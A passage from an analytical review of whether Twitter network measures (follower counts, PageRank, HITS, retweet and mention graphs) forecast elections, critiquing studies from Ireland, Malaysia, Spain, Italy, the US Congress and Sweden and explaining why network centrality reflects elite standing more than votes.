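Leaders' accounts matched the vote slightly better than party accounts did. Pedro Sánchez, the Socialist prime minister, had the most followers of any leader (2.44 million), but his party came second. Santiago Abascal of Vox followed with 1.77 million, then Alvise Pérez, who leads a much smaller party, with 1.46 million. The leader of the PP was not in the top three.

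### Do more elaborate scores help?

PageRank and HITS take into account who a party's followers are, so they might correct a misleading follower count. Tsintzou (2016) tested this in a Greek diploma thesis, *Election Analysis and Prediction of Election Results with Twitter*, using the Irish general election of February 26, 2016. She downloaded the parties' followers, the accounts that followed those users and the accounts those users followed, which gave a graph of about 127 million accounts and 368 million links.

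She then compared the four largest parties using five smaller graphs, which included only party followers who had at least 5 followers of their own and no more than 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000. The upper limit removed celebrities such as Barack Obama, who followed the Irish Labour Party but had few voters in Ireland among his 40 million followers.

Besides PageRank and HITS, Tsintzou used an absorbing random walk. The walk starts at a user and repeatedly moves to a random account that the current account follows, stopping when it reaches a party. For example, a walk from a user who follows many Sinn Féin followers is likely to end at Sinn Féin. She treated the chance of ending at each party as the user's probability of voting for it, and averaged these probabilities over all users.

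The table shows the best of the five graphs for each method. The results are rescaled so that the four parties add up to 100%. The last column gives a recalculated MAE because the measure Tsintzou calls the mean squared error is the square root of the summed squared errors.

| Forecast | Fine Gael | Fianna Fáil | Sinn Féin | Labour | MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 36.3 | 34.6 | 19.7 | 9.4 | |
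| Equal shares | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 10.5 |
| Share of followers on election day | 17.9 | 18.7 | 38.1 | 25.3 | 17.2 |
| Absorbing random walk | 14.1 | 15.4 | 41.3 | 29.1 | 20.7 |
| PageRank, total for a party's followers | 20.8 | 22.6 | 31.5 | 25.0 | 13.7 |
| HITS authority of the party's account | 23.9 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 21.5 | 10.6 |
| PageRank, average per follower | 28.7 | 28.1 | 20.2 | 23.0 | 7.1 |
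| HITS authority, average per follower | 30.8 | 30.9 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 4.9 |

Ranking the parties by follower count gave a badly wrong order, with Sinn Féin first and the two largest parties last. The random walk was even worse, and the total PageRank of a party's followers was still less accurate than predicting equal shares for every party. All three measures depend heavily on how many followers a party has. Only the averages clearly beat equal shares, because dividing by the number of followers removes the effect of Sinn Féin's large following and measures how prominent a party's typical follower is.

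The average HITS score did well, but it may not measure support. In the graph that produced the 4.9 in the table, 84% of Sinn Féin's followers followed none of the other three parties, compared with 41% for Fine Gael and 43% for Fianna Fáil. People who follow several parties are often journalists, activists or others with a professional interest in politics, and they probably have more connections in such a graph. A high average may therefore reflect attention from political insiders, which Fine Gael and Fianna Fáil would probably get as Ireland's traditional governing parties.

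Tsintzou applied eleven network measures to five graphs, which gave 55 forecasts of one election with four parties, Ireland's in 2016. With that many forecasts, the best one is likely to look good partly by luck. The 2011 result was a poor guide to this election, because Labour fell from 19.5% to 6.6% and Fianna Fáil rose from 17.5% to 24.3%, so a network measure had a good opportunity to do better. But even the best forecast put Labour at 19.1%, more than twice its actual share. Tsintzou concluded that the network alone cannot predict an election.

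*Predicting elections from social media* makes a wider comparison, applying tweet counts, sentiment analysis and network scores to the same data. The researchers collected 3.4 million tweets about elections in Malaysia (14 parties), India (15) and Pakistan (11). Each party was a node, with a link from every user who tweeted about it. Users who mentioned each other were also linked. The researchers scored the parties by PageRank, density, betweenness (how often a party lies on the shortest path between two other accounts) and eigenvector centrality (similar to PageRank but without random jumps).

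| Best result of each kind, MAE in points | Malaysia | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tweets or users | 1.63 | 1.35 | 5.55 |
| Sentiment | 2.01 | 1.71 | 3.44 |
| Network | 2.96 | 1.51 | 5.39 |

The network scores were not the most accurate in any of the three countries. The comparison slightly favored sentiment, because the researchers tried up to sixteen versions of the sentiment measures and only four network measures, which gave sentiment more chances to do well by luck. But the network scores also relied on the text, since the researchers built the networks only from tweets that a classifier had marked as positive. They left out networks of all mentions because the errors were high. These results therefore do not show that links can replace reading the tweets.

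The best network measure also differed by country. It was PageRank in Malaysia, density in India and eigenvector centrality in Pakistan. A forecaster who used India's best measure for Malaysia would have had an MAE of 4.57 points instead of 2.96, and could not have known this before the vote.

India's result has a simple explanation. The researchers used the inverse of density, so that a sparser network gave a higher predicted vote share. If a party's network has N accounts with an average of k links each, then:

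density = k/(N − 1)

1/density = (N − 1)/k

Unless the average number of links per person differs a lot between parties, the inverse of density is roughly proportional to the number of people in the network, so it is close to a count of the users who tweet about a party. The most accurate method in India was such a count, with more weight on recent tweets. The success of density in India is weak evidence that the pattern of links matters, since a count of people would do as well.

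The researchers also compared how well the methods ranked the parties, using the share of party pairs each put in the wrong order. They concluded that network scores gave the closest ranking in India and Pakistan. But in their own figures for India, counting tweets that named a single party did best, with 7% of pairs in the wrong order against 9% for the best network scores. In Pakistan, the best network scores had 16% of pairs wrong, the same as one of the sentiment measures and slightly better than tweet counts at 19%. With 11 parties there are 55 pairs, so these differences are only one or two pairs.

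The large errors for Pakistan came mostly from one party. Almost two-thirds of the tweets mentioned Imran Khan's Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), and some methods overestimated its vote share by as much as 50 points. The methods underestimated the share of the winner, the Pakistan Muslim League (N), by 9 to 14 points. PageRank reduced both errors more than the other network measures did, but sentiment analysis reduced the overall error by much more. Leaving PTI out brought the MAE of the various methods down to around 3.5 points.

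In Malaysia, predicting a repeat of the last election's result would have been more accurate than every Twitter method, with a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.73 points. The same method did much worse in Pakistan, with an MAE of 6.26 points, partly because PTI had boycotted the previous election. These baseline figures need some caution, because the paper also gives a root mean square error of 3.65 points for Malaysia, five times the MAE. With 14 parties, the root mean square error can be at most about 3.7 times the MAE (the square root of 14), so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong.

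Researchers have also built networks from hashtags instead of accounts. A group in Italy used tweets from the nine days before the Democratic Party's leadership primary between Matteo Renzi, Gianni Cuperlo and Giuseppe Civati. They linked hashtags that appeared in the same tweet and measured the betweenness of each candidate's hashtag. A candidate whose hashtag connected many topics would score highly, even if few people followed him. The forecast errors fell as they included more hashtags.

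The researchers had 60 results to predict, from three candidates in 20 regions, many more than a national comparison of parties provides. But their main result, which halved the error of simple tweet counts, came from sorting the tweets by candidate and fitting an equation, not from the network. The mean squared error was 0.0044, a typical miss of about 6.6 percentage points. They also fitted the equation to the real results in most of the 60 cases before predicting the rest, which is impossible before an election. They described the network measures as promising and left a proper evaluation for later.

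### Networks change less than votes

The summary of *Predicting elections from social media* claims that network information stays stable when discussion surges. This cannot be tested with the paper's figures, because they give each party only one network score per campaign. Studies from Germany, Spain and Italy mostly support the claim.

Politicians' positions in the Twitter graph are likely to be stable over time. Follows change slowly, and users tend to retweet the same few people whatever the topic. Researchers also usually add up retweets and mentions over weeks, so one day's links have little effect on the total.

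Lietz and colleagues compared the hashtags, retweets and mentions of German politicians from week to week. In the week of the television debate between Merkel and Steinbrück, 65% of the hashtags were new, the highest proportion of any week. But neither the debate nor the election led any party to start retweeting another party's politicians to any notable degree. Mentions were less stable, because politicians from several parties began to mention Steinbrück. The researchers could not compare follows in this way because Twitter did not let outsiders collect the necessary history.

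Spain provides the clearest comparison between two elections, because it voted in December 2015 and again in June 2016 after the parties failed to form a government. Martin-Gutierrez, Losada and Benito (2018), in *Recurrent patterns of user behavior in different electoral campaigns*, collected about 1.8 million tweets for each election, covering the 15 days of campaigning and the three days after, and built mention and retweet networks for both. The table also shows clustering, which measures how often two accounts linked to the same account are also linked to each other.

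| | December 2015 | June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the mention network | 354,079 | 319,961 |
| Average links per account, mentions | 3.85 | 3.91 |
| Average links per account, retweets | 2.81 | 2.87 |
| Clustering, mentions | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Clustering, retweets | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Votes for the PP (millions) | 7.24 | 7.94 |
| Votes for Podemos and United Left (millions) | 6.14 | 5.09 |
| Votes for Ciudadanos (millions) | 3.51 | 3.14 |

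The networks had almost the same shape in 2015 and 2016, but the PP gained 14 seats and 700,000 votes. Podemos and United Left, two left-wing parties that stood separately in 2015 and together in 2016, lost about a million votes in total. Their accounts mentioned each other much more in 2016, which reflected the alliance, but a forecaster who took the extra links as a sign of growing strength would have been wrong.

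However, these figures describe the whole network and not any party's place in it. If the PP and Podemos had swapped all their followers, retweets and mentions from one election to the next, every network figure in the table would have stayed the same. The closest evidence to a party-level test is what the researchers call efficiency, the number of retweets an account receives for each message it posts. Politicians from the four main parties had similar distributions of efficiency in both elections, although the largest of these parties had twice as many votes as the smallest. This measure would therefore not help to tell the parties apart.

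The 2022 Italian retweet networks do allow a comparison of individual politicians' positions. *Finding Hidden Swing Voters in the 2022 Italian Elections Twitter Discourse* divides the data into the weeks before the campaign, the month of campaigning and the five weeks starting on election day. The table shows the correlations between politicians' scores in different periods.

| Measure | Before and during the campaign | During and after | Before and after |
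|---|---|---|---|
| In-strength (retweets received) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| PageRank | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| VoteRank | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Simple retweet totals were quite stable, but PageRank and VoteRank were not, so whether network information is stable depends on the measure. It is hard to know whether the changes in PageRank reflect politicians rising and falling or only noise. One way to tell would be to check whether they match changes in votes.

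The changes in the Italian VoteRank rankings do not seem to have forecast the election well. Carlo Calenda, who led the centrist alliance of Azione and Italia Viva, ranked first among politicians before and during the campaign, but his alliance won about 8% of the vote. Giorgia Meloni, whose party Fratelli d'Italia won 26% and who became prime minister, took first place only after the election. VoteRank was of some use, since she was in the top three throughout, along with Calenda and Giuseppe Conte of the Five Star Movement. But newspaper readers would already have known that Meloni and Conte were among the main party leaders.

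Changes in the number of retweets were equally misleading. Luigi Marattin, who belonged to the same centrist alliance as Calenda, had the largest growth in retweets between the first two periods and the largest fall after the election. A forecaster who relied on this growth would have expected a surge for a party that finished far behind the leaders.

The previous election result already shows which parties are large. Forecasters need to predict changes in support, and a score that hardly changes cannot help them do that. The Irish Labour Party still had more followers in 2016 than either of the parties that finished first and second. Tsintzou suggests that people who followed Labour when it was popular had never unfollowed it.

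### Links and sentiment in 74 studies

Each of these studies covers only a few parties, so pooling many of them should give a more reliable picture. Skoric, Liu and Jaidka (2020) pooled 74 studies in *Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data*, extending their earlier review of 45. They compared forecasts that used sentiment, what they call structure, or both. The table shows the averages for each group, with the number of estimates in brackets. R² is the share of variation explained.

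| Forecast based on | MAE (points) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 4.40 (104) | 0.49 (65) |
| Structure | 5.03 (103) | 0.61 (114) |
| Both | 2.93 (25) | 0.62 (26) |

Sentiment has a smaller average error than structure but a lower R². The error matters more for a forecast because, as in Sweden, a method can separate large parties from small ones and still get their shares wrong.

The gap in error between sentiment and structure is small, however. The meta-analysis reports a standard deviation for each average, but these figures appear to be standard errors, because they shrink as the number of estimates grows. If so, the difference of 0.63 points has a standard error of about 0.57 and could easily be chance. Combining both methods reduces the error by 2.1 points compared with structure alone, with a standard error of about 0.9, which is more convincing. The reduction of 1.5 points compared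 with sentiment alone is less certain.

"Structure" is also a much wider category than position in a network. In their earlier review, Skoric and colleagues explain that it includes both centrality scores and simple counts of mentions, retweets, likes and followers, and that most studies relied on simple counts. The category would therefore include the German tweet counts of 2009. The average for structure mostly reflects how well counting works, and is little help in judging whether PageRank or HITS would improve on it. Skoric and colleagues recommend centrality measures for future research because spammers and very active users can easily inflate counts. Their argument is reasonable, but the Irish and Asian results give it little support.

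Forecasts that measured sentiment with a machine-learning classifier trained on examples had an average error of 3.64 points, compared with 6.43 for those that used a dictionary of positive and negative terms. Combining machine learning with network structure gave the lowest average error, 2.14 points, from 20 estimates. Adding network structure to dictionary-based sentiment gave 4.83, but from only five estimates. Network structure therefore seems most useful as a supplement to good sentiment analysis, perhaps because it shows how many people a favourable message reaches.

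These averages probably make the methods look more accurate than they are. Each study can contribute several estimates, so a team that tried many versions of a method counts many times, and estimates from the same election are not independent. Researchers are also more likely to publish forecasts that worked, and most of them knew the election result when they designed their forecasts. The standard errors do not reflect any of this. The earlier review found that combined forecasts were best, with an average error of 2.30 points, but it had only nine estimates for them.

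The two reviews also differ on R². In the earlier one, which covered only elections, sentiment and other content features had a slightly higher average than network features, 0.63 against 0.60. In the later one, which also covers forecasts of opinion polls, network features are ahead by 0.11. The order depends on which studies the reviewers included, so neither review is a sound basis for concluding that network features explain more than content does.

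An average error across countries doesn't show how hard each election was to forecast. In Ireland, with four parties and large changes since the last election, an MAE of 2.93 points would have been an excellent result. In Malaysia, it would have been four times the error of a forecast that every party would repeat its previous share. Skoric and colleagues conclude that social media forecasts are still less accurate than traditional surveys on average.

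## What does network position measure, if not votes?

Network scores forecast elections less accurately than surveys do, but they often put party leaders and other prominent politicians near the top. Some researchers who were not trying to forecast anything have studied the links among members of a parliament and compared each member's position with signs of influence outside Twitter, such as a leadership post. Their results suggest that links between politicians mostly reflect standing among politicians, senior officials and the journalists who cover them.

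### Leadership posts and headlines

*Analysis of multiview legislative networks with structured matrix factorization* covers 348 Irish political accounts as well as the British MPs, with follow, retweet and mention graphs for each country. PageRank and HITS normally score one graph at a time, so the paper introduces a method that combines all three. The method treats each graph as a table with a row and a column for every politician, and approximates the tables with a much smaller set of numbers. The researchers choose network statistics to guide the approximation, which lets them emphasise politicians in a particular kind of position.

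The politicians who ranked highest tended to hold leadership posts, and the rankings correlated with the number of headlines about each politician in a later period. The method used only links, so the graphs clearly contained information about who mattered. The correlation with headlines is more interesting because the headlines came later. But party leaders make headlines whatever they do on Twitter, so the correlation does not show that a central position leads to more press coverage.

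Other parliaments show a similar pattern. Borge Bravo and Esteve del Valle's *Political Polarisation and Network Leaderships in the Catalan Parliamentarians' Twitter Network* found that party leaders were still at the centre of communication, although some other members had also become prominent. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025) maps 433 German MPs by who followed them in July 2023, placing MPs with many of the same followers close together. MPs at one end of the map's second dimension tended to be important members of their parties. The followers were Twitter users in general, so even the public's choice of whom to follow partly reflects rank within a party.

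### Which senators get a response?

*Measuring Influence in Twitter Ecosystems using a Counting Process Modeling Framework* (Xia, Mankad and Michailidis, 2014) provides a more detailed test, using the US Senate. It draws on about 200,000 tweets and 4,671 follow links among 120 accounts, collected from April 2009 to July 2014. Most of the accounts belonged to senators, and the rest to President Obama, two federal bodies, news organisations and journalists.

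They wanted to measure who gets others to respond, not just who has followers. In their model, each account has a rate at which it retweets and mentions others, and every account it follows multiplies that rate. If j follows i, the multiplier is:

(M(i) + 1)^(α(i) + β(j))

Here M(i) is how active i is, α(i) is how well i provokes responses and β(j) is how readily j responds. Xia and colleagues estimated α and β from the data, then added up the multipliers over a politician's followers:

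influence(i) = ln(the sum of (M(i) + 1)^(α(i) + β(j)) over every follower j of i)

Suppose a senator has 60 followers in the network, M is 9 and α + β is 0.3 for each follower. Each multiplier is 10^0.3, or about 2, so her influence is ln(120) = 4.8. Another senator is equally active and has 80 followers, but α + β is −0.3. His multipliers are about 0.5 and his influence is ln(40) = 3.7, so he scores lower despite having more followers. A senator who has no effect on anyone has multipliers of 1, and her influence is the logarithm of her follower count.

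Xia and colleagues then tested whether influence predicted senators' leadership scores from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress. The scores run from 0 to 1. The regressions cover 98 senators and control for party, age, sex and years in the Senate. One version uses the raw score s and the other uses ln(s/(1 − s)), a common transformation for numbers between 0 and 1.

| Period used to measure influence | Raw score: coefficient (p-value) | Raw score: R² | Transformed score: coefficient (p-value) | Transformed score: R² |
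|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, 2009 to 2014 | 0.062 (0.027) | 0.311 | 0.437 (0.160) | 0.114 |
| November 2012 to January 2013 | 0.072 (0.008) | 0.328 | 0.452 (0.132) | 0.117 |
| January 1 to March 1, 2013 | 0.074 (0.009) | 0.327 | 0.504 (0.110) | 0.119 |

Influence is significantly related to leadership in all three periods with the raw score, but not with the transformed score, even at the 10% level. Xia and colleagues describe the full-period coefficient as significant with both scores, which is wrong for the transformed one. The transformation gives a lot of weight to senators with scores close to 0 or 1, so this result is not decisive, but a solid relationship should hold with both scores.

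The relationship is also small. The R² of 0.311 includes the control variables, and the reported t-value implies that influence contributes only about 0.04 of it. In the transformed version, influence contributes about 0.02 of the 0.114. Replacing influence with PageRank, which is calculated from the follow graph, gives an R² of 0.276, barely above the roughly 0.273 that the controls would reach alone. Twitter activity therefore explains a little of the variation in senators' leadership scores beyond party and seniority, and the follow graph explains almost none.

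Xia and colleagues conclude that senators who steer their colleagues' conversations on Twitter tend to be more influential in passing legislation. They measure influence with GovTrack's leadership score, which is calculated by applying PageRank to records of which senators cosponsor each other's bills. The test therefore compares one network position with another, not with success in passing legislation. Cosponsoring a bill is a public sign of support for a colleague, much like a retweet, and most bills never become law. The regression also cannot show whether Twitter activity leads to influence in the Senate or the reverse.

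The rankings show how important journalists are in this network. In the early summer of 2014, seven of the ten most influential accounts belonged to news organisations or journalists, with the *Financial Times* first. Senators often retweeted or mentioned coverage that supported their agenda. Mark Begich of Alaska was among the five most influential senators over the full period, but he lost his seat in November 2014.

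### Congress on Twitter and Bluesky

Fink, Fullin and colleagues (2023), in *A centrality measure for quantifying spread on weighted, directed networks*, collected the tweets of 475 members of both chambers of Congress over four months in 2022. A link runs from one member to another if the second retweeted, quoted, replied to or mentioned the first, and the link's weight is the proportion of the first member's tweets that got such a response from the second.

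*Leadership and Engagement Dynamics in Legislative Twitter Networks* (Luque and Sosa, 2024) uses this graph to test whether Twitter creates new leaders or favours existing ones. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had outgoing links to 210 colleagues, more than anyone else. Kevin McCarthy, the House Republican leader, had 157. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and Steve Scalise, the second-ranking House Republican, were also in the top five. Bobby Rush of Illinois was the only one of the five without a leadership post. Each of Pelosi's tweets drew an average of 0.94 responses from colleagues, compared with 0.16 for the average member.

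Luque and Sosa treat incoming links as responses received, but Fink and colleagues' definition implies that they are responses sent. Luque and Sosa's reading would mean that nobody in the dataset responded to Chuck Grassley, one of the most senior senators, in four months. More likely, he responded to nobody. Outgoing links are therefore the better measure of influence over colleagues, and they support Luque and Sosa's conclusion that Twitter mostly reinforces existing leaders.

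More elaborate scores gave different results. The accounts with the highest HITS scores, both as hubs and as authorities, were all House Republicans, although Democrats controlled both chambers. The six largest groups in which all members were linked to each other each contained 13 Republicans, mostly from the hard-right House Freedom Caucus. This looks like the tightly knit community effect, in which a dense group dominates the ranking. The scores still had some use, since Mike Johnson, then a little-known congressman, had the third-highest authority score and became Speaker in October 2023.

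Simple counts did well in another test. Fink and colleagues simulated how a message would spread through the graph if each member who responded had one chance to pass it on. They compared the resulting ranking of members with rankings by several centrality scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The total weight of a member's outgoing links had a tau of 0.949, and PageRank had 0.515. PageRank gives higher scores to accounts that receive links, which in this graph are the members who respond, so its low tau probably reflects the direction of the links. The test also relies on simulated spread, not tracked messages. *Comparing Probabilistic Influence-Spreading Centralities to Commonly-Used Centrality Measures* (Luhtala, Kuikka and Kaski, 2026) uses the same data.

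After the 2024 election, many Democrats moved to Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter. *Who Leads in the Shadows?* (2025) compares three graphs of Democratic members of Congress there. The follow graph has 15,015 links, 31% of all possible links. The mention graph has 1,434 (3%), and the repost graph, the equivalent of retweets, has 468 (1%). The researchers identified 182 members with accounts but do not explain why their graphs have 219 nodes.

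Party leaders such as Hakeem Jeffries and Elizabeth Warren were central in the mention and repost graphs. In the follow graph, the most central member by two measures was Marcy Kaptur of Ohio, who had no leadership post. Her closeness was 0.95, so almost every other account was one step away. The researchers suggest that she may have hidden influence, but she could also have reached that score by following nearly all her colleagues, which is easy to do.

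The researchers also conclude that Senate leaders formed fewer links, because a term for Senate leadership has a negative coefficient in their models. But that term measures whether links connect members of the same status. Its negative coefficient means that links tended to connect leaders with other members, as they would if ordinary members were reposting and mentioning their leaders.

The network positions of members outside the leadership can change a lot. Dwight Evans of Pennsylvania was among the least influential members in the 2022 Twitter data but was central in the Bluesky repost graph. With only 468 links in that graph, a few reposts could account for the difference. The researchers did not compare any of their scores with polls or press coverage, so their evidence of hidden influence comes only from the graph.

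### Does standing among peers bring public attention?

A politician with a strong position among colleagues could reach a wider public through their retweets. The best evidence on this is about organisations rather than individual politicians. Hanke, Sicakkan and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Actors' Struggle for Attention*, studied 503 parties, governments, international bodies and campaign groups in the European debate on migration from 2014 to 2020. Using 17 million tweets in 13 languages, they built a graph of retweets among these organisations and counted how often accounts outside the group retweeted each one.

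Organisations with more retweets from their peers also got more from the public. After controlling for followers and number of tweets, each additional standard deviation of peer retweets (about 23) went with 67% more public retweets, with a 95% interval of 24 to 124%. Retweeting others made no significant difference, but for organisations with many followers it went with less public attention.

Each standard deviation increase in the number of triads an organisation belonged to (groups of three organisations that retweet each other) was associated with 36% fewer public retweets. Organisations with many retweets from peers probably belong to more triads too, which would partly offset the 67% more public retweets associated with peer retweets. An organisation one standard deviation higher on both would get only about 7% more public retweets (1.67 × 0.64 = 1.07). Having links mostly to organisations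 with similar views was associated with 35% more public retweets.

Hanke and colleagues found that retweets from peers help to predict retweets from the public but do not determine them, so the two kinds of attention are related but separate. They do not claim that attention from peers causes attention from the public. An organisation that publishes important news would get both. EU institutions were the most central accounts in the network, and most of them never stand for election.

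### Influence, attention and support

These studies point to three quantities that forecasts from network position tend to conflate. The first is a politician's influence over colleagues and journalists, meaning whether they repeat her arguments, back her bills or report what she does. The second is public attention, or how many people notice her. The third is electoral support, or how many people vote for her or her party. A politician can have any one without the others. Angela Merkel had no Twitter account in 2013 and won easily, while the Pirate Party had plenty of attention and few votes.

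Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2017), in *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, argue that researchers confuse attention with support because they test their measures in only one way. A good measure of support should agree with other measures of support, such as polls, and should not agree better with something else. Forecasters rarely check the second condition. Jungherr and colleagues compared mentions of German parties in the three months before the 2013 election with the polls and the result. Mentions differed strongly from both, and their daily changes matched media events, news coverage and controversies instead of changes in the polls. Attention jumps after a scandal or a gaffe, while support usually moves slowly.

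Network links measure different things depending on who creates them. Follows from fellow MPs, for example, are evidence about a politician's standing in parliament, and follows from strangers are evidence about fame. The table gives a rough guide.

| Link | From politicians and journalists | From the public |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | Standing among colleagues | Attention built up over years |
| Retweet | Influence over what colleagues pass on | Support for a message |
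| Mention | Conversation, alliance or dispute | Attention at the moment, friendly or hostile |

Follows between politicians come closest to measuring elite influence, but they are a crude measure because following someone takes little effort and partly reflects who works with whom. On Bluesky, being in the same chamber multiplied the odds of a follow by about 15. Retweets and mentions between politicians are better evidence of who is influencing colleagues at a particular time, because they require a response to something specific.

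Mentions come closest to measuring public attention, since people mention politicians they dislike as well as those they admire. Borge Bravo and Esteve del Valle found that Catalan politicians' follow and retweet networks were more divided along political lines than their mention network. Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues describe mentions as a way of communicating with or alluding to someone, and retweets mainly as a way of broadcasting messages. Mentions are also more common than retweets between leaders of different countries. *Networks of Power* (2019) found that world leaders' mention network was about twice as dense as their retweet network.

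Retweets are the closest measure of support. *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (2026) uses them to estimate users' opinions, assuming that people who retweet a message agree with it and care enough to pass it on. That is reasonable for most retweets, but people can agree with a message without voting for its author. Arnaboldi, Passarella and colleagues (2017) studied 304 Italian MPs and 18 European leaders and found that many of their links began as a by-product of tweeting about a topic, and that their most frequent contacts changed quickly. They concluded that politicians use these links partly for public signalling and self-promotion. A retweet from an MP may therefore show which side she wants to be seen on. A voter's retweet is better evidence of opinion, though voters who retweet are more politically active than most of the electorate.

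## Why can a politician be central on Twitter and still lose?

A voter who retweets a politician probably supports her, but a politician with many such voters can still lose. *The 2018 Swedish Election Campaign on Twitter* (Sanhueza Petrarca, Tyrberg and Wilson, 2019) counts how often people mentioned the candidates who won seats in Sweden's general election of September 9, 2018. Four of the five most-mentioned candidates led the Centre, Liberal, Left and Green parties, which each won between 4.4 and 8.6% of the vote. The Social Democrats and the Moderates together won 48%, but neither party had a separate account in use for its leader.

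At least seven things can cause such a mismatch, and several may be at work in the same election.

### Twitter users differ from voters

If a party's supporters are unusually likely to use Twitter, its politicians collect disproportionately many links for the votes they receive. According to NTNU's *Why Social Media Data Don’t Tell Us Very Much About Public Opinion*, an article about Norway, active Twitter users are typically younger and better educated than the population, and far more of them are men. Politicians and journalists are also heavily over-represented.

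The clearest figures on votes come from the British Election Study, a long-running academic survey. Number Cruncher's *We knew social media wasn't representative, but these numbers are incredible* compares how Twitter users voted with how everyone else did.

| Vote | Twitter users (%) | Everyone else (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 general election, Labour to Conservative | 37 to 31 | 31 to 38 |
| 2016 referendum, Remain to Leave | 68 to 32 | 46 to 54 |
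| 2017 general election, Labour to Conservative | 54 to 27 | 39 to 45 |

In all three votes, the side that won among Twitter users lost nationally. Facebook users' votes were closer to the population's, with 54% for Remain in 2016 and a Labour lead of 10 points in 2017.

People who write about politics are an even narrower group. Barberá and Rivero (2015), in *Political discussions on Twitter during elections*, studied 12,000 Spanish users during the 2011 election and 50,000 Americans during the 2012 presidential election. Users on the far left and far right took a disproportionately large part in the discussion. According to their LSE blog version of the article, most people who wrote about politics were men, and users were more concentrated in cities than the general population.

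Pollsters adjust unrepresentative samples by reweighting them, so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the electorate. Suppose people under 35 are 20% of voters but 50% of Twitter users, and that 60% of younger users and 30% of older users support a party. Its support among users is 45%. Reweighting by age gives 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36%. But this corrects only the skew that comes from age. If older Twitter users differ from other older voters, and only 25% of all older voters support the party, its true support is 32%.

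Mellon and Prosser (2017), in *Twitter and Facebook are not representative of the general population*, compared social media users with a nationally representative sample. According to Number Cruncher, they attributed the political skew of Twitter users to their demographic profile, and the same explanation accounts for the skew's growth between 2015 and 2017. If so, weighting by characteristics such as age and education should remove most of the skew in Britain.

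The two attempts that Gayo-Avello found in the forecasting literature were less successful. In his own study of the 2008 US presidential election, he found the ages of about 2,500 users by matching their names and counties with public records, then weighted their tweets by each age group's participation in the 2004 election. This reduced the mean absolute error by only about a ninth, from 13.10 to 11.61 points. In the other, two Dutch researchers weighted tweets about the 2011 senate election by the users' presumed party leanings. The result was no better than a simple tweet count, and they needed opinion polls to estimate the leanings.

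Weights that work for one event may also fail for another. Gayo-Avello describes a Pew Research Center study in which reactions on Twitter were sometimes more liberal than public opinion and sometimes more conservative, apparently because different users reacted to different events. Weighting all Twitter users to resemble the electorate would not correct for differences in who joins each conversation.

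A forecaster who uses links also needs to know each follower's age and education, which profiles rarely give. Researchers in the United States can match some accounts to voter records, but only for people whose name and location identify them.

### A few accounts produce most of the activity

Most Twitter users rarely post. According to FTI Consulting's *Unmasking the keyboard warrior*, which draws on Pew data, the most prolific 10% of American users write 80% of the tweets. Retweet and mention graphs therefore mostly reflect the preferences of a small minority.

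Suppose 100 heavy users and 900 light users retweet politicians from two parties, and the heavy users send 80% of the retweets. If 60% of the heavy users and 40% of the light users prefer party A, and everyone retweets only the party they prefer, A gets 56% of the retweets, but only 42% of the users prefer it.

Politicians also differ widely in how often they post. Three of the 228 Swedish members of parliament elected in 2018 who had accounts wrote almost a fifth of the group's roughly 23,900 tweets during the four-week campaign. One of them, Jan Ericson, a Moderate, wrote more than 2,300. In a regression by Sanhueza Petrarca and colleagues, sending 100 more tweets was associated with about 2.2 times as many mentions, after controlling for factors such as party leadership, age and incumbency. Party leaders received about 46 times as many mentions as other members. Posting probably attracts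 mentions, since people reply to what they see, but politicians who receive many mentions also have more to answer.

Counting each person once per party corrects much of this, and the follow graph is less affected because a user can follow an account only once. But a count of distinct people still leaves out everyone who doesn't use Twitter for politics.

### A small party can be well organised

A party whose members all join Twitter and follow each other can look large without attracting any voters. If a party has n accounts and each follows a proportion d of the others, the number of links inside the party is:

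internal links = d × n × (n − 1)

The number of links within a party grows roughly with the square of its number of accounts. At a density of 0.16, a party with 150 accounts has about 3,600 internal links and one with 300 has about 14,400. This is how the Pirate Party came to dominate the German follow graph of 2013.

Party policy affects which politicians join Twitter. Sanhueza Petrarca and colleagues review research on the 2010 British and Dutch elections, in which some parties encouraged their candidates to tweet and offered them training. The British Conservatives and Dutch populist parties restricted what their candidates wrote, to avoid scandals. Dutch candidates were also more likely to join if their party had lost seats in the previous election. A large number of accounts can therefore be a sign that a party is in trouble and looking for new ways to reach voters.

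Sanhueza Petrarca and colleagues found no strong influence of party on Twitter use among the Swedish members of parliament elected in 2018. Younger members and those placed higher on the party list were more likely to have an account. The data covers only candidates who won seats, so it cannot show whether small parties that won none were unusually active.

Alternative for Sweden, a new nationalist party made up largely of former Sweden Democrats, had a large presence on Twitter before the election. According to DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch*, most of the activity seemed to come from real people, some of whom had created accounts only to amplify the party's content. The newspaper Dagens Nyheter found that 15 accounts had written half of the 14,000 tweets with the party's campaign hashtag. The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) analysed tweets about the election and found that about a quarter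 of the expressions of support for any party were for Alternative for Sweden. The party won at most 1.1% of the vote, since nine other parties took 98.9%.

FOI's retweet graph had the same tilt, with seven of its ten most retweeted accounts belonging to a cluster of users who criticised immigration. The agency had collected tweets with a few election hashtags and keywords, which some groups may have used more than others, so the graph may exaggerate those groups' prominence on Twitter as a whole.

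In a graph of politicians, a forecaster can leave out links within each party, as in the German case. The distortion from these links is much harder to remove in a graph that includes the public, because no list identifies a party's activists.

### Links can come from outside the constituency

An American congresswoman needs votes from one district, but anyone in the world can follow her. A nationally famous candidate may have more followers than her rival but fewer who can vote in their district.

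*Who Follows Whom?* (Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that distance matters more online than this objection implies. The study matched about 1.1 million Twitter accounts to US voter records and analysed the 17.5 million follow links between them, collected from September 2020 to January 2021. Geographic proximity was the strongest predictor of who followed whom.

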